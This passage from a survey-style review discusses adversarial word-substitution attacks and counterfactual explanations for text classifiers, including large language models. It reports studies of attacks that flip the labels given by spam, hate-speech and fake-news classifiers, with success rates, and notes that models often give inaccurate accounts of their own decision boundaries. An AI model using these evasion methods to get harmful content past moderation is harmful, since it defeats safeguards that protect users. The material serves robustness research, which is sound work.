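In the synonym embedding, a developer can require the label to stay the same up to a distance of 0.7, which covers the two harmless edits and excludes "dreadful". No limit works in the ordinary embedding. With a limit of 0.2, the classifier can still mislabel the text containing "splendid", and any limit that covers "splendid" also requires the label to stay the same for "dreadful".

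Finding an aligned distance for every possible input is as hard as the classification task itself. Someone with such a distance and a set of labelled examples that includes every label could classify any new text correctly by copying the label of the closest example, because that example would always have the same true label. A synonym embedding can still get the order of distances right for some words.

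Tramèr and colleagues argue that standard datasets contain other clues that usually go along with the true label, and that these keep ordinary accuracy from falling further when a network ignores real changes. In their digit images, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, though it doesn't make the image an 8. A network can rely on such a clue and do well on the test set. Training on rotated and shifted images reduced the problem, but networks that had also been trained against large changes still did worse on the edited digits than an undefended network.

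### Balanced adversarial training

Chen and colleagues tested whether language models show the same trade-off. They used two sentence-pair tasks, MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI, and QQP, which is about duplicate questions. For each trained model, they measured the failure rate under a synonym attack and under an antonym attack. The synonym attack could change any number of words and succeeded if the predicted label changed. The antonym attack could change one word and succeeded if the predicted label stayed the same.

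They compared normal training, SAFER's training with random synonyms, and A2T, a fast form of adversarial training that searches with gradients. They also proposed a method of their own, *balanced adversarial training*. It gives the model a text x together with a version with synonyms, x_s, and a version with an antonym, x_a. It then adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

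Here d is the distance between two texts in the model's internal representation, and m is a margin. With m = 1, distances of 0.1 to the synonym version and 0.3 to the antonym version give a penalty of 0.8. The model can reduce it by moving the synonym version closer or pushing the antonym version away, so training corrects the distance as well as the labels. The table shows the two attacks' success rates against BERT, where lower is better:

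| Training | MNLI: synonyms | MNLI: antonyms | QQP: synonyms | QQP: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym attacks and the worst against antonym attacks. The antonym attack also succeeded more often after SAFER training on two other datasets and with RoBERTa. SAFER changed BERT's ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points on MNLI and 0.1 on QQP, so accuracy alone would not reveal the greater vulnerability to antonyms.

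Chen and colleagues conclude that classifiers made more robust to synonyms miss more changes, but the results for A2T don't fit this well. On BERT, A2T reduced both failure rates, and on RoBERTa it raised the antonym rate by no more than two points. The trade-off may therefore come mainly from SAFER's heavy use of random substitutions, which it makes without checking whether they fool the model. Results also varied with the type of edit. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI.

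Balanced training reduced both kinds of failure compared with normal training, but it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms. It may have done well on antonyms partly because training and testing both used antonym substitutions. Nobody checked the edited pairs by hand. Chen and colleagues assumed that an antonym changes the true label, and chose tasks and labels for which this is usually the case. They give an exception in which changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't affect whether the sentence implies outdoor activities. The assumption would be even less reliable for long film reviews, where reversing one phrase often leaves the verdict unchanged.

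### Counterfactuals as training data

People can edit a text so that its true label changes. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked people to do this to film reviews and pairs of sentences with as few edits as possible, then added the edited texts to the training data with their new labels. Sentiment classifiers trained only on the original reviews did much worse on the edited ones, and those trained only on the edited reviews did much worse on the originals. Classifiers trained on both did well on both.

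These human edits have an advantage over those from an explanation program, which returns only edits that flip the classifier's label. If the true label has changed too, the classifier already labels the edited text correctly, and training on it changes the classifier little. For "A long film with a dreadful cast", labelled negative, a training step lowers the weight of "dreadful" in proportion to P(positive), which is 0.09. With "laughable" instead, P(positive) is 0.62, so the classifier wrongly labels the text positive and the training step is larger. A person asked to write a negative version might well choose "laughable", but a search for flips would reject it.

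Later results were mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models on sentence pairs with human-written counterfactuals and found that the models generalised no better than those trained on a similar amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2022) suggested that this happens because people tend to edit only some of the words that matter, so a classifier can learn to rely on those and neglect other useful evidence. If every edit to a film review replaced an adjective, for example, the edits would not train the classifier to handle negation or sarcasm. Doing well on texts edited in the same way is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is better in general.

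Programs can produce counterfactuals more cheaply. Altmeyer and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues in which adding Polyjuice's edits to the training data improved robustness on several tasks. They also describe a method by Luu and Inoue that generates counterfactuals for the training texts the model is least certain about. But developers need to check the labels of generated edits. In the study of FIZLE and FLARE described earlier, people often judged that an edited film review still had its original label, so a developer who gave every edited review the new label would be training on many wrong labels.

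### One search for both

While searching for a counterfactual, Altmeyer and colleagues' *Counterfactual Training* saves an unfinished version as an adversarial example. The saved version keeps the original label, though the search is moving toward a different label, chosen at random.

The program compares the finished counterfactual with a real example of the target class, rather than simply adding the counterfactual to the training data under its new label. Training raises the class's score for the real example and lowers it for the counterfactual. This makes it harder for unrealistic inputs to pass as members of the class, so later searches have to end closer to real data.

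Altmeyer and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets: four synthetic ones, four tables of housing, income and credit data, and the MNIST images of handwritten digits. None of them contained text. Compared with normal training, the method reduced the distance between counterfactuals and real examples of the target class by 15.6% on average. The reduction was about 10% on three of the four real tables and insignificant on the fourth, which predicts income. Networks trained this way also resisted gradient attacks much better, in some cases keeping most of their accuracy when the normal network's fell almost to zero. Each half of the method helped on its own, but combining them gave the most consistent robustness.

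These comparisons were with an ordinary, undefended network, and Altmeyer and colleagues say they did not aim to beat the best specialised defences. The attack tests also count every changed label as a mistake, so they measure only the first of the two requirements.

A version for text would have to solve a problem that SP-Defense leaves open. The program could not assume that an unfinished counterfactual keeps its original label, because the first word swapped in, such as "dreadful", may already change the correct label.

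## What changes when the classifier is a large language model?

A developer can use a general language model as a text classifier without training it, by writing a prompt such as "Is this review positive or negative?" and adding the review. The model then writes the label. Attackers and explainers can still look for words that flip that label, but the service running the model may return the label without a score, and the prompt is now part of the input. They can also ask the model which edit would reverse its answer.

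### Searching without scores

Companies that sell access to large language models often return only the text of the answer, which leaves an attacker in the hard-label position. But the attacker can ask a language model, unlike BERT, how confident it is. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) asked the model for up to 20 guesses at the label, then for a confidence level for each guess, worth from one point ("lowest") to five ("highest"). They used each label's share of the points as a rough estimate of its probability. Their attack tried synonyms for at most five randomly chosen words and kept those that lowered the estimate for the correct label.

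| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Flip rate with stated confidence | Flip rate of the best earlier hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 (short film reviews) | 90.6% | 19.7% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG's News | 61.6% | 30.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 60.2% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 87.9% | 17.9% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AG's News | 66.0% | 38.3% | 26.4% |
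| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 59.9% | 39.3% | 31.0% |

On SST-2 with Llama, a successful attack took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 and 171 for two earlier hard-label attacks. The flip rates are low compared with BERT's in earlier tests, but this is weak evidence of robustness because the attack can change at most five randomly chosen words. Some of the new labels may also be correct for the changed text. In one review, the attack changed "a refreshingly serious look at young women" to "a blithely serious heed at young women". Replacing "refreshingly" raised the estimated probability of "negative" from 0.13 to 0.33, and replacing "look" raised it to 0.78. But replacing "refreshingly" also removed the review's clearest praise, so some readers might agree with the new label.

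A language model may also give the same text different labels on different runs, so a changed label doesn't prove that the edit caused it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, measured this for Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI announced in September 2026. Jev reads a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and returns an answer with probabilities instead of writing text. When they sent unchanged requests again, 0.17% of the answers were wrong. They therefore sent each edited request three times and counted a flip only if at least two answers were wrong. If errors were independent, chance alone would produce this with a probability of about

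3 × 0.0017² ≈ 0.000009

Real errors probably cluster on texts near the decision boundary, so the risk there is higher.

### When the prompt is part of the input

A prompted classifier's label, f(p, x), depends on the prompt p as well as the text x. A word substitution that flips the label may therefore stop working when the developer rewords p. An attacker who writes only x can't change p, but a researcher can test edits to both.

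Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, did this with 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge. They let attack programs edit the instruction and the question but not the four answers. One edit replaced the cue "Answer:" with "note". The programs could read the probabilities of the four answers, because the models ran on the researchers' own machines. The table compares BAE, which swaps words, with DeepWordBug, which introduces spelling errors:

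| Model under attack | Accuracy before | After BAE | After DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 53% | 61% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 47% | 47% |

Size alone gave no protection. The versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters each lost 17 points to BAE.

Changing one word in an exam question can change the right answer, so some of these losses may not be mistakes. A stricter run with Mistral-7B reduced this problem by counting an edit only if the other two models still chose the original answer, since the edit had then probably left that answer correct. Mistral's accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen's stayed at 74% and Llama's rose to 71%.

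Guo and colleagues tested the hard-label attack LBA on the same film review sentences and found that GPT-4o was harder to fool than BERT but still quite vulnerable.

### Rewording works only with a search

In other tests, GPT-4o looked almost immune. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested PromptAttack, an older attack that uses fixed instructions to add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase. On five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, it flipped at most 1.2% of the labels that GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B had got right. Formento and colleagues found similar flip rates, between 0.3% and 3.6%, when they had a model swap words in its own input without any search.

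These low rates are due more to the attack than to the classifier. In a sample of Hu and colleagues' attacks on Jev, a single proposed rewording flipped 0.8% of correct answers. With a search of up to 256 queries per text, synonym substitution alone flipped 9.1%, and a successful attack typically took 109 queries.

Sultana and colleagues' own attack uses language models to rewrite the whole text and adapts to the target's answers for up to eight rounds. It succeeded far more often:

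| Dataset | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Second spam dataset | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Fake news | 65.5% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| Hate speech | 96.8% | 98.9% |

Here a language model, rather than a person, judged whether the rewritten text was similar enough to the original. When Sultana and colleagues read some of the results, they found hate speech that had become less aggressive, spam with placeholders instead of links and phone numbers, and fake news with invented scenarios. Many of the new labels may therefore have been correct. All the hate speech rewrites that changed GPT-4o's label also changed the label given by a 2017 classifier that was not used in the attack. This could mean that the attack was strong, but it would also happen if the rewrites had removed the hate.

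### How many flips survive a label check?

Before counting flips, Hu and colleagues used language models to review each edited text and discard it if the correct label had changed. The rules were stricter for edits that had fooled at least one classifier. This left 571 of 822 word-level edits. Jev's 9.1% flip rate covers only these, so it is corrected for label changes, as judged by the language models.

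The same edits flipped 3.2% to 10.4% of correct answers on eight open models. Two of these models score the text against each option instead of generating an answer, and they were about as vulnerable as the rest (8.4% and 10.4%). The researchers ran no new search against any of the eight, so a dedicated attack would probably flip more answers. Adding a bad argument for a wrong answer worked much better than swapping words. It flipped 77.2% of Jev's correct answers, so synonym substitution is a comparatively minor threat to this kind of classifier.

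Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, report flip rates before and after a similar check. They attacked Jev with a set of programs that included TextFooler, a particle swarm attack, and others that change spelling or rewrite sentences, and then gave the edited texts to five similar models. An attack on a text succeeded if any program's edit produced a wrong label. An edit passed the check only if GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both still gave the original label. These are the results for 50 reviews from SST-2:

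| Classifier | Flip rate | Flip rate after the label check |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| KEV | 70.2% | 34.0% |
| AutoTrust | 75.5% | 24.5% |
| OpenJEV | 64.6% | 16.7% |
| Bosun | 68.1% | 31.9% |
| Liquid D1 | 77.6% | 38.8% |

The check confirmed 78% of Jev's flips but only 26% to 50% of those on the other models. An edit that turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one should flip every accurate classifier, while an edit that exploits a quirk of Jev often won't work on other classifiers. Texts whose true label changed therefore make up a larger share of the flips that transfer to other classifiers than of all flips. The check may also reject valid attacks that fool one of the judges.

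Jev's 73.5% here is compatible with its 9.1% in Hu and colleagues' test because the two tests differed. Lan and colleagues combined several kinds of edit and used short reviews, where one word can express the whole opinion. Hu and colleagues' figure covers only word swaps, in material such as support tickets. Most of their reference answers were also answers that Jev gave consistently over ten runs, which may have favoured questions that Jev answers firmly.

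Lan and colleagues later selected 141 edits that tended to fool several models, had people review each one, and tested the edits on 24 more models. All 24 made some mistakes, and the lowest flip rate was 11.4%.

### Asking a model to reverse its own label

A language model can also write a counterfactual explanation of its own decision. In three queries, the model labels a text, writes a minimal edit that should get the opposite label, and labels the edited text. The third query needs a new conversation, because a model with the earlier exchange in its context may repeat the label the edit was meant to produce.

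*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applies this procedure to ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews and, in a second task called e-SNLI, decided whether a statement follows from a paragraph. The table gives the results for the basic prompt. "Text changed" is the edit distance as a share of the length of the longer text.

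| Model | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: text changed | e-SNLI: flip rate | e-SNLI: text changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 49.6% | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3B | 43.7% | 24.8% | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 30.0% | 64.8% | 24.0% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 11.7% | 87.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 39.1% | 52.8% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3B | 21.6% | 19.8% | 55.4% | 26.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 27.2% | 80.0% | 21.4% |
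| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 19.5% | 84.4% | 24.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 25.8% | 94.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 22.0% | 93.7% | 23.1% |

Larger models reversed their own labels much more often. Across all the tests, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The smallest Llama changed half of the review on average but almost never reversed its label.

Changing a fifth of a film review is a lot for an explanation, and far more than CLOSS typically needed, though Kalyvas and colleagues describe the edits as close to the original texts. In the paper's example, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". This flips the label but doesn't show the reader which of the three complaints mattered.

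Kalyvas and colleagues also varied the prompt. In one version, the model wrote its edit in the same conversation as its original label. In another, it first listed the words behind the label and then changed only those. They conclude that listing the words makes the edits smaller but less likely to flip the label. Their results only partly support the claim about flipping. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and task, the flip rate was 62% with the basic prompt, 63% when the model listed words first and 65% when it kept the conversation. Listing words did lower the rate for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks.

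People had marked the passages that supported each text's label, so the researchers could measure what share of the changes fell inside those passages. On the reviews, this share rose from 33% for the smallest Llama to 50% for the largest, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen.

A high flip rate doesn't show that a model can predict its own behaviour. If an edit turns all the praise in a review into criticism, nearly any sentiment classifier will change its label, and larger models are better at writing such edits. The prompt also refers only to "the classifier", so the model isn't told that it is explaining itself. To separate self-prediction from editing skill, researchers would have to test whether a model's edits flip its own labels more often than they flip those of an equally accurate model.

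### Reversing the label with a small change

Predicting one's own behaviour matters more when the edit has to be small. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested this with tables of data put into words, because nobody can list every possible film review. In the income task, for example, the model read a person's age and level of education and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000. There were only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers had the model label all of them and could then look up the closest one with the other label. They measured how far a self-written edit x′ overshot this closest flip x* by

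excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

Here the distance d is the average change across the features, with each change divided by that feature's range. Ages ran from 17 to 96, so changing age by 20 years and keeping education the same gives a distance of ½ × 20/79 = 0.13. If a change of four years would have been enough, a distance of 0.03, the excess is 0.10.

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on predicting income, house prices and heart disease. When the models weren't asked to keep the change small, they flipped 97% of their income predictions on average. The edits were often extreme. To get a house valued above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. All of o3's edits flipped its prediction, but the mean excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42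 for houses and 0.50 for heart disease.

When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the average flip rate on income fell to 36%. The edits that worked were very close to the boundary, with an excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. The edits that failed usually stopped short of it. No model found the closest flip for more than 32% of the records in any task.

Among the possible reasons for the failures, Mayne and colleagues considered an unstable decision boundary, which could make a correct edit fail. To test this, they reworded the income prompt in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of the edits that had failed, 91.4% failed under every wording. They also considered poor arithmetic, but o3 correctly picked the closest of four records in all 1,000 trials and still couldn't produce edits that were small and reliably changed the prediction.

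In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict what the model itself would answer. The traces often referred to some other model whose decision boundary was inaccessible. Explicit instructions to make such predictions raised the flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its answers in a separate conversation.

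The tables had at most four features and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models or to reviews. A model can move a review across the decision boundary with one strongly negative word, but it has no equally obvious choice when it must decide whether a prediction changes at age 34 or 38.

### Do counterfactuals help a model name its important words?

Writing a counterfactual might still help a model identify the words that mattered most to its label. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* by asking GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B to list those words for their own sentiment labels. In one version, the model listed the words directly. In the second, it first wrote a counterfactual and compared it with the original. In the third, it listed the words, then wrote a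 counterfactual and used the comparison to revise its list.

To score a list of important words, the researchers blanked out those words, had the model fill the gaps to reverse the sentiment, and then asked it to label the result. The score is the share of labels that flipped. With GPT-4o on SST-2, the single most important word scored 0.62 in the direct version and 0.69 when the model wrote the counterfactual first. On whole IMDb reviews, the top three words scored 0.44 and 0.46 respectively. Each dataset had only 100 reviews, so the gains were seven reviews and two reviews. Across all the tests, using a counterfactual produced anywhere from eight more flips to eight fewer.

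The score is also a doubtful measure of importance. In "A long film with a superb cast", the word "long" counts slightly against the film. But if it is blanked out, a model could fill the gap with "terrible", which might well flip the label and give "long" the highest possible score. Tan and colleagues did not compare the lists with randomly chosen words, which had worked nearly as well as top-ranked ones in the tests of iFlip.

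### Failed flips and failed searches

When a model writes an edit that is meant to reverse its own label and the label stays the same, the model has given a wrong account of its own behaviour. A very small model may fail because it can't write a sensible edit at all, whereas o3 wrote precise edits but predicted its decision boundary incorrectly.

Some failures are useful to a developer. Suppose a model labels the film sentence positive, replaces "superb" with "laughable" to make it negative, and then labels the result positive again. Readers would call the new sentence negative, so the model has misclassified it. A search for flips would not return this error because the label stayed the same.

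An external search tests each candidate edit on the classifier instead of predicting its effect. It returns an edit only if the label changed, so its explanations are true of the classifier at least for that run. A failed search shows only that none of the candidates it tried worked. The disadvantage is that many calls to a large model are expensive. A self-written flip takes three queries, while Tan and colleagues put LIME and SHAP at 100 to 1,000 calls per decision.

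The two approaches also work together. If the model's edit flips the label, a program can undo unnecessary changes, as some attacks do. Suppose a model rewrites the film sentence as "A slow film with a dreadful cast", which the film classifier scores at −3.0. Changing "slow" back to "long" gives −2.3, which is still negative, so one extra query shows that "dreadful" flips the label without "slow".
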